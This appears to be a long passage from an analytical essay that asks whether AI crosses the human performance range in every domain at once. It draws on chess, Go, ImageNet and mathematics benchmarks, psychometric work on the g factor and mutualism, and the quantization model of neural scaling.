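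The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It puts the bottom of the human range at a 1957 program rated about 800, according to a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source for the rating. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the year AI passed the top of the range, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human player, Garry Kasparov, 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Using 1997 as the end date would still give forty years.

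According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Go programs had surpassed human beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

The dates for draughts are less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 probably played at beginner level or better. In 1994 the program Chinook became champion without beating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six draws.

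StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) measures the period from the game's release, when a programmer could probably already write a bot that beat a new player, to the match in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's main circuit. AlphaStar had not reached the top of the human range by then. A year later it could beat 99.8% of players, but some were still better (Fortune, 2019).

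ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph, is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the bottom of the human range on five people who tried the task without training. With five guesses for each image, they typically got 19% wrong. The top is based on the better of two volunteers who studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That volunteer got 5.1% wrong. AI's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015.

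The three-year figure for ImageNet is short partly because the best human performance is low. Nobody sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories professionally, so the test compares people who had no practice with somebody who had a little. The best chess players have practised since childhood and can study centuries of other people's games. The human range in a task therefore widens as people train for it, regardless of how similar their brains are. AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence might show a narrower range than board games because training may affect it less.

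The starting point also matters a lot. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, by AI Impacts, reports that automated systems for diagnosing this eye disease began just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it. Crossing that last small part of the human range took more than three times as long as crossing the whole range in ImageNet.

Engineers built all of these systems for one task, often in small groups with little money. A reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that old chess programs also used an inefficient method. They examined possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth, and each additional move of depth multiplied the work, so exponentially faster computers brought only steady improvement. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a better method and went from random play to superhuman chess within hours of training. That looks like the very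 fast crossing Yudkowsky had in mind. But researchers needed decades to find the method, and by then other programs had passed the best human players.

### Alexander's explanations for slow crossing

Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's diagram very convincing. He took it to mean that AI could reach the level of an average person on January 1 and Einstein's level on January 2. He changed his mind because AI had a record of crossing the human range slowly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he tried to explain why.

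He accepted that mutations might explain why people differ, but found it puzzling that the gap between an average person and Einstein could be comparable to the gap between a mouse and an average person. He suggested that brains may be badly suited to the tasks in question. In his analogy, a child has a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second. People who are bad at chess may be using their brains similarly inefficiently, while masters have learned to use more of the brain's power. If so, an early chess program matches weak players because they apply so little of their brains' power to the game, and it must improve a great deal to match masters.

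Alexander saw a problem with this. Driving draws on sight and movement, which brains evolved to handle, so people should all be near their best at it. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time at a level between the worst and best human drivers.

He also considered that a machine might spend little time at human level in any one skill. It could be far better than people at judging distances and far worse at coping with ice, and fall within the human range only on average. Seven years later, this "jagged profile" became a common description of language models. He found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often. A commenter replied that people compare themselves with computers only in contests where both have a chance, and not at tasks like filling in spreadsheets.

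Alexander's last explanation is that Hofstadter was right. He sketches a scale of animal intelligence on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's level, it would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein's, most of them spent in the human range. As rough support, he cites a sample of 46 men in which the largest brain exceeded the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres, about as much as the smallest exceeded a chimpanzee's.

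A wide human range would not rule out a sudden rise in AI ability. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein quickly, so if the distance is that great, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Crossing a wide range of performance could then take little extra effort, and AI might do it quickly. He noted that chess programs and self-driving cars had not progressed this way. He wrote too early to consider pretraining, which looks more like scaling up an existing design.

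### How fast general models crossed in mathematics

General models' progress is clearest in mathematics, where they have improved much faster than chess programs did. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, writes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem just three years after announcing that its models were good at grade-school mathematics. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians had been unable to solve it since the 1930s.

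Different tests cover different parts of that range. The research group Epoch AI combined results from several school competitions, mostly of medium difficulty. According to its *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, language models went in about a year from solving only the easiest of these problems to scoring 88% in 2025. AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) notes that this is the level of the world's best high-school students. Professional mathematicians work on different problems, which may have no known answer and take months.

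Epoch AI made Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test for this upper part of the range. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. Scientific American called the questions challenging even for an academic mathematician. The average adult and most people with a mathematics degree would score zero, so the whole test lies near the top of the human range.

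When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Changes to the test explain some of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If the faults in all 19 problems made right answers count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looked, and the real improvement from there to 83% was smaller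 than the scores suggest. But the faults cannot account for most of the rise from 5%.

Matching a score to a level of human ability is harder. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini-high did almost as well on the hardest of the original three tiers as on the whole test. The post concludes that some supposedly research-level problems needed few ideas, so a middling score did not mean a model was equal to either a clever student or a researcher. A near-perfect score leaves less room for this doubt. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told QbitAI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Probably no single person could match Astra's score, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics and take even a specialist in the right branch hours or days.

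Solving open problems goes beyond the human range, at least when people have tried hard to solve them. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. AI solved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026, in some cases with a good deal of human help. That is more than were solved in all of 1992 to 2025.

Models scored lower on a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. No person had solved any of the problems, so Astra's score of 3% does not place it below the best mathematicians.

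AI took about three years to cross the human range in mathematics if the crossing began with grade-school problems in 2023, or six if it began with GPT-3's unreliable arithmetic in 2020. In chess, it took 49 years. Developers now increase their effort much faster, so these times don't mean that the range is eight or sixteen times narrower in mathematics.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the difference in years between chess and mathematics comes from faster growth in effort. If computers doubled in speed every two years, chess programs gained about 24-million-fold in hardware during those 49 years. Aschenbrenner's rates imply that effective compute grows about ninefold a year, or about 700-fold in three years and 500,000-fold in six. Chess therefore took a little over seven tenfold increases, and mathematics took between three and six. The chess figure leaves out better algorithms,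 and the mathematics figure leaves out post-training and the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem.

Mathematics may also be an unusually quick case, because a computer can check many of its answers. A fast crossing of the human range in mathematics therefore supports the premise more for subjects with checkable answers than for work like editing Patel's videos.

If AI takes several years to cross the human range, it can be at human level in every domain at once even if it enters the range at different times. Suppose that AI enters the human range in different domains over a period of three years and takes five years to cross each one. For two years it will be in the human range in every domain, better than some people and worse than others. If each crossing took only six months, AI would leave the range in the first domain long before it entered it in the last. A wide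 human range makes it easier for AI to be roughly human at everything, and delays when it will have passed the best people at everything.

### Yudkowsky's admission in 2025

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the diagram was completely wrong to show a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, and attributed this partly to "youthful idealism".

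In his own defense, he wrote that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He was probably referring to his disagreement with Christiano over how soon AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. He added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

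Five years is short compared with 75, but the percentage depends on counting every year equally. If the computing power used for AI tripled each year, the last five years would account for more than 99% of the total. By that measure, AI spent nearly all of its history in the human range. The later starting date supports Yudkowsky's argument more. If AI was at the village idiot's level in 2024, then in mathematics it went from there to proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's most famous open problem, by November 2026. That took between two and three years, and most of the progress came after his admission.

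Yudkowsky's remark started an argument about what the diagram had claimed. Some readers thought it concerned only the enormous space above Einstein, and that nothing AI had done since 2008 could count against it. This persuaded one critic, who had long considered the diagram an obvious mistake and now apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky told the critic there was nothing to take back. His remark had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

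The 2008 post supports the readers who defended Yudkowsky, because it discusses brain designs and the range of intelligence above humans but gives no length of time. He did give one in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, where he expected a fast, local rise in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former colleague recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Even a two-year crossing of the human range is far slower than that.

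Other defenders doubt that the test has happened yet. They argue that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an immense store of knowledge, or that they move slowly through the human range because they learn by imitating people. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might still cross that range in days. Evidence from current models cannot refute this, since nobody has built such a machine. But this defense no longer ties the narrow range to pretraining, and anyone who uses it to defend the diagram cannot also cite language models' rapid progress in mathematics as evidence for the diagram.

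## The premise that one general ability underlies most skills

The idea that one ability underlies most skills is older than language models and rests on two main observations. Humans acquired a huge range of skills in a short time by evolutionary standards, and people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### From handaxes to nuclear plants

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago. People now farm, run nuclear plants and fly to the Moon, and chimpanzees do none of these things. Natural selection can't have prepared people for each of these activities, because skill at nuclear physics never helped early humans have more children. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about takeoff, Yudkowsky argued that selection for chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain that could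 do all the rest. Selection adds only a few genes at a time, and a chimpanzee has only genes that did well at chimpanzee tasks. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain made it capable in many fields together, so there must be "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once".

If Yudkowsky is right, at least one kind of mind has a common ability, but in 2021 he doubted that pretraining produces that kind of mind. He thought that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns, which gave a model a weak grasp of any subject with a large dataset. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a conversation from the same year with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, he accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for people who expected more from scaling. But it did not convince him that a GPT model with over a thousand times as many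 weights would equal a person.

The human case is also a poor example of skills in different domains arriving together. Farming is about 10,000 years old, modern chemistry is less than 300, and spaceflight began in 1957. These dates are close only by the standards of evolution. Brains changed little in between, so people needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, as well as general ability, to become chemists. Human evolution therefore supports the premise of a common ability much more than the premise that skill in each domain follows without separate work.

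### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. An individual gains little by passing knowledge on to the next generation, even if the group would gain a lot in the long run. So a simple change that would have made apes much better at sharing knowledge could have been available for a long time without spreading. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find general ability early, while those systems are still weak, and then improve it gradually.

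Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), and a commenter on the post offered an analogy. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra late will learn it quickly because of years of practice with physics. Measuring only the physicist's algebra skills would show a sudden jump, even though their physics skills had not changed suddenly.

Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from humans, and had then assumed that it would develop smoothly. He agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and he found it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a person. But he saw no reason for it to stay weak for years once its developers give it a hundred times as much computing power. Evolution did not pass through an animal with 95% of human generality and a tenth of human impact,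 and he thought this was because minds don't work that way, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how abruptly a common ability would appear, and Christiano's reply is compatible with such an ability. But it is a problem for the argument that AI reaches human level in all domains at once, because developers who want useful systems will often work on one profitable domain at a time. They may build excellent translators and programmers before they find an ability that covers every domain. Yudkowsky himself said that gradient descent had provided another way to gain ability in some domains.

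Ngo thinks developers will probably miss some simple but powerful changes to their AIs, as evolution did. In 2020 he gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every such change. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as Ngo thinks they did with GPT-3. General ability would then be a by-product of training for something else, as it was in evolution, and could again appear suddenly.

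### Bigger brains or better teachers

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and size may account for most of the difference between them. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites neuron counts as some evidence that primates gained better hardware rather than a new way of thinking. Brain mass grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.6 among rodents and 1.1 among primates, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 13 times. Primates can therefore fit more neurons into a skull, and signals travel shorter distances between them. An elephant's cerebral cortex is twice as heavy as a human's but has a third as many neurons.

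Yudkowsky did not believe there was a giant algorithmic innovation between chimpanzees and humans, only a much earlier one that let the brains of some primates or birds scale better. Ajeya Cotra asked why the matching step in AI should lie in the future, when it could be the invention of neural networks or of the method for training them. If she is right, the chimpanzee argument supports scaling up pretraining, an approach Yudkowsky distrusted. At the rates Aschenbrenner used, effective compute triples in about six months. But neurons aren't units of compute, so this isn't an estimate of how long AI needs to get from chimpanzee to human.

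The rival explanation is culture. Ngo believes that chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack language, teaching and skilled imitation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of copies lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. Small improvements in copying therefore make a large difference, since a chain lasts 10 steps at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A species that kept losing its inventions could start to accumulate them, even if no individual had become much cleverer.

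Experiments give this explanation some support. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and much better on social ones. If humans simply had more of one general ability, the children should have done better on both. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite their smaller brains.

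These results cannot settle the question, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Adult humans would outperform chimpanzees at nearly everything, but they have also had years of conversation and schooling, so comparing them with chimpanzees could not separate the effects of brains from those of culture.

If culture made people so broadly capable, a model trained on much of what people have written starts with a large part of that advantage. Its breadth would then come from the range of subjects in its data rather than from a common ability, and it should be weak wherever people have not written down what they know. Toner's examples of the grant manager and the experienced laboratory scientist fit this prediction well.

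The cultural explanation also removes a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability. Early humans improved their language and knowledge together, each making the other more valuable, while language models have had that knowledge from the start. Ngo told Yudkowsky that AI training would involve no such sharp cultural shift. Yudkowsky replied that AI would probably have other thresholds, since developers can keep adding computing power to an AI but nobody can join human brains together.

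Another version of the evolutionary argument is that evolution built brains that learn much faster than evolution does, and AI training might likewise create something inside the model that learns faster than the training process. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Even if it held, the jump in ability would come from a new kind of learning inside the model, which the pretraining argument does not assume.

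### What test scores show about people

The average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test, higher than about 98% of people, will typically score about one standard deviation above average on another, higher than about 84%.

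Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for an unseen quantity that could account for these correlations. They call it *g*, for general intelligence. In the simplest model, with every test rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a person's score on test *i* is

score_i = λ_i·g + s_i

where s_i is specific to the test. This has the same form as the earlier equation for an AI's ability in a domain. The correlation between two tests is the product of their weights λ, and *g* accounts for a share λ_i² of the variance in test *i*. If every weight is 0.7, every correlation is 0.49 and *g* accounts for 49% of the variance.

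In real test batteries, the general factor, *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a typical case, in which correlations among four tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41 and *g* accounted for 40% of the variance. Even among people, then, at least half of the variation in scores usually comes from something other than *g*.

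The genetic evidence is similar. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, a common factor accounted for an average of 46.8% of the genetic variance in 12 tests. Its weight was 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning but only 0.26 for reaction time.

### Correlations without a common cause

These figures describe differences among people, and several mechanisms could produce them. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, warn that finding one general factor does not imply one general intelligence module in the brain. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* causes test scores to correlate, as temperature causes thermometers to agree, or only summarises the scores, as an economic index summarises many numbers without causing them.

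In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that mental tests could correlate without a common cause. In his theory, as described in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), the mind has many small "bonds" and each test draws on a sample of them. If two tests use 100 bonds each and share 50, and the strength of each bond varies independently from person to person, the tests will have a correlation of 0.5. Every pair of tests in a battery could overlap this way even if no bond is shared by all of them.

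Critics of Thomson's theory object that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, though they should draw on few bonds. Thomson also never identified the bonds with anything psychological. Conway and colleagues try to fill that gap with attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, which many tests require alongside verbal or spatial skills. In their model, strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another, so somebody who loses track of the goal will fail a spatial puzzle however good their spatial skills are. Better attention would raise scores on many tests, but only for people whose attention had been limiting their scores.

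Under mutualism, the theory that van der Maas and colleagues favour, separate abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. The model is

dx_i/dt = a_i·x_i·(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ M_ij·x_i·x_j/K_i, summed over the other abilities *j*.

Here x_i is the level of ability *i*, a_i is its speed of growth, and K_i is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. M_ij is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

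x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij·x_j

Suppose a person's vocabulary and reasoning would each reach 3 on their own, but each also gains half of the other's level. Both settle at 6. If another person's vocabulary would reach 6 on its own and their reasoning would still reach 3, vocabulary settles at 10 and reasoning at 8. The second person reasons better only because of their larger vocabulary. Across a population, the two abilities will be correlated even if the levels they would reach on their own are not.

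When all the links are equally strong, this model implies the same correlations as a single *g* with equal weights. Scores from one occasion therefore cannot show which model is right. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues, who point out that any data with only positive correlations will support a general factor, whether or not one exists.

Following people over time gives better evidence. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this and the theory of a single *g* does not, though the study covered only two abilities. Gignac objects that *g* is already stable at the age of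 three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan dispute this objection.

The argument about AI could hold even without a single *g*. If Thomson was right, training that improves widely shared processes would help with every task that uses them. If mutualism is right, training in one domain would help others through transfer. But the argument would then need evidence of this overlap or transfer in AI models, which human test scores do not provide. Ilić and Gignac also found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models, but the same rival explanations could account for it.

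### Why *g* cannot locate human level

Even if *g* were a single mechanism, that would not show how much common ability a machine needs to reach human level in each domain. Correlations do not depend on averages, so if everybody scored 30 points lower on a vocabulary test, its correlations with other tests would stay the same. IQ scoring also hides differences in level by setting the human average to the same number on every test. An average person scores 100 in both arithmetic and recognising shapes, but a pocket calculator is far better than the average person at arithmetic and can't recognise shapes at all.

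Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. Its presence in deer does not put them close to human level at anything. For the same reason, Ilić and Gignac object to calling a human level of ability "artificial general intelligence", since general intelligence in people occurs at every level.

### Generality as a threshold

AI might reach human level in every domain at once if generality were something a system either has or lacks. Thane Ruthenis argues that it is in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), by analogy with computers. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis thinks human thought is similarly universal, because people can form a concept of anything mathematics can describe and then use it as a unit in further thinking, as when they treat a mass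 of traders as "the market". A planner that can use any such concept would be able to work in any domain. On this view, language models in 2023 had a very large library of ready-made methods but could not develop new ones outside training.

This view helps the pretraining argument less than it seems, because Ruthenis does not expect larger language models to cross the threshold. A system can also be general without being good at anything. People had general intelligence for thousands of years while living as hunter-gatherers, and Ruthenis expects a weak general AI to look almost the same from the outside as an AI without generality. The ability needed to reach human level could still vary by domain.

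One commenter on the post objected that Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve, since even a computer with only one kind of instruction can have it, so by analogy neural networks may have passed the threshold for generality in the 1990s. Ruthenis answers that generality also requires a planning algorithm that can use whatever concepts the system forms. The same commenter noted that people once thought logic, strategy games, language and art required a general core, and that AI then managed each of them through separate engineering.

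A quantity can also grow gradually before it reaches a sharp threshold. One reader gives the example of the sum a + ar + ar² + …, which equals a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. By analogy, an AI just below the threshold for generality could already be useful in many domains.

Mathematics is a good test of the threshold view. Ruthenis argued that no AI could specialise in it, because inventing a new field of mathematics takes the same machinery as creative thought about anything else. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that AI trained by gradient descent without much general intelligence would be worse at science than the village idiot. Patel notes, however, that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. Either the solution required general intelligence, in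 which case AI has it and still lacks some ordinary skills, or people can automate one of the most demanding kinds of thinking without it.

Defenders of the threshold view can reply that the solution may have combined existing concepts without requiring generality. They can also say that AI may have crossed the threshold so recently that its other skills have not caught up, or that it may do badly at video editing because it lacks suitable tools. If generality is the explanation, AI should soon improve at many neglected tasks without separate training for each.

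### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To give a system one overall score, somebody has to divide tasks into types and decide how much each type should count. Equally reasonable ways of doing this could give the same system very different scores.

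Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI's abilities are so jagged. An image classifier may be reliable on most photographs and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that the system lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people do. A high IQ score also doesn't prove that an AI has broad ability. IQ tests are informative about people because their scores correlate with their other abilities, and that correlation may not hold in a machine.

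The psychologist Howard Gardner believed that human intellectual skills are largely separate. The average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between scores on different tests counts against a strong version of that claim, at least for the skills psychologists usually test. But standard test batteries leave out much of what people do with their brains, such as grasping objects and responding to other people's emotions.

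The lack of a natural scale matters less to the pretraining argument than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion suggests. The weights given to different tasks affect a ranking only when each of two systems beats the other at something. An AI that was better than people at every task would rank higher under any weights, even if it were a million times better at arithmetic and only slightly better at diplomacy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ, but a difference in architecture does not guarantee that people will be better at anything.

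Their view is a more serious problem for the claim that AI enters the human range in every domain at about the same time. They expect AI to become broadly capable without ever having a range of abilities like a person's. It would then be far beyond people in some domains before it reached the level of an ordinary adult in others.

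## How a single training objective produces many skills

The way pretraining works gives some idea of whether to expect a common ability in a language model, which people's test scores can't show. Pretraining lowers one number, the average loss, over text of every kind, and different skills make different passages easier to predict. Grammar rules out "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Completing "the capital of Burkina Faso is" requires knowing a fact. If a receipt lists items at £4.20, £3.50 and £1.80, a model that can add will give a high probability to a total of £9.50, while one that can't has to spread its probability over many amounts. The last line of a proof is easier to predict for a model that can follow the argument.

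Suppose each token depends mainly on one skill. The loss is then

loss = Σ p_k·ℓ_k

where p_k is the share of tokens that depend on skill *k* and ℓ_k is the average loss on those tokens. Learning a skill lowers the total a lot if many tokens depend on it, or if the model predicts those tokens much better with the skill than without it.

Some useful skills lower a model's average loss so little that the change could be invisible on its loss curve. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on each of those tokens. If it learned to add perfectly, its average loss would fall by only 0.0023. The loss on OpenAI's own test text fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

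### Separate skills behind a smooth curve

The power law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 has a simple form. With a constant added for the part of the text that no predictor could foresee, such as the winning numbers in a report on a lottery, it is

loss = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here C is compute, L∞ is the unpredictable part, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues left out L∞ and found an α of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The curve stayed smooth as compute grew by many factors of ten. This does not necessarily mean that everything the model can do improves just as smoothly.

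Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained how a smooth curve could come from many abrupt steps. They made three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
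3. The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law, so the share of tokens that depend on quantum *k* is proportional to k^−(1+α).

If a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining loss comes from the tokens that depend on the quanta it hasn't learned. The shares of those tokens add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α. So if the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its number of weights, the loss follows a power law in the number of weights, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

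In an invented example, skill *k* matters for 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens, which is a half for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. For rare skills this is almost 1/k², so α is 1. The loss is 1 on a token whose skill the model lacks and 0 on every other token. A model with the first *n* skills then has an average loss of exactly 1/(n+1). Suppose also that a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, and that one skill is crucial in each of the domains from the earlier example.

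| Domain | Place of its skill in the order | Share of tokens | Training tokens needed | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 9th | 1 in 90 | 9,000 | 0.1 |
| Law | 99th | 1 in 9,900 | 990,000 | 0.01 |
| Diplomacy | 999th | 1 in 999,000 | 99.9 million | 0.001 |

If developers use ten times as much text each year, the model learns law about two years after bookkeeping, and diplomacy about two years after law. Its loss falls steadily, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in text. When the model learns law, its loss falls from 0.0101 to 0.0100, a drop too small to notice on the curve.

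A single training objective can therefore produce skills years apart. The order in the example depends on how often each skill helps to predict the text, not on how hard people find it. Developers can also change the order by changing the text. If they added enough legal material for the crucial skill to matter for one token in 90, the model would learn law at about the same time as bookkeeping. Developers ordinarily make such choices in pretraining, and Raschka gives the example of deciding how much code to include in the training mix.

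Real quanta would be much smaller than a profession. Michaud and colleagues' examples include continuing a numbered sequence and predicting where a line will end in fixed-width text. Law would draw on thousands of quanta, some common and some rare. If each domain's quanta were spread evenly through the order in which a model learns them, a model that had learned half of all quanta would have half of those needed for each domain, and all the domains would improve together. AI could reach human level in different domains years apart only if the quanta they depend on differed in how often they help with prediction. Diplomacy may well depend on quanta that help less often. People write a lot about negotiations, but negotiating skill probably helps to predict only a few of the words.

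### Experiments on the order of learning

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial problem with several hundred tasks. Each input named a task and gave a string of ones and zeros, and the network had to predict whether three particular digits contained an odd number of ones. Each task used different digits, so learning one didn't help with another. The researchers made some tasks much more common than others, following a power law. Loss on each task stayed near chance and then dropped sharply, usually earlier for the common tasks, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly.

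Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in ordinary language when they studied Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but on others it fell gradually, perhaps because many quanta help to predict them. Average loss followed a power law in the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.08. If the quantization model is right, a model with ten times as many quanta would have a loss only about 17% lower, so even a small fall in loss can involve many new skills.

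Later experiments suggest that frequency isn't the only thing that determines the order in which networks learn skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a "domino effect", in which a network starts to improve at one skill just as it finishes learning another. In one of their models, the skills compete for a limited resource during training.

Skills can also build on one another. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) made a version of the artificial problem in which some tasks combined several simpler ones. Networks learned the combined tasks much faster when they also trained on the simpler ones, and sometimes they needed this broader training to learn even a narrow skill.

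This finding supports the argument that domains reach human level together. If advanced work in law, medicine and diplomacy all depends on one skill that models learn late, such as keeping track of a long chain of reasoning, models might get much better at all three soon after learning it. But the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and nobody has shown that professional work depends on a single skill of this kind.

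### The dispute over emergent abilities

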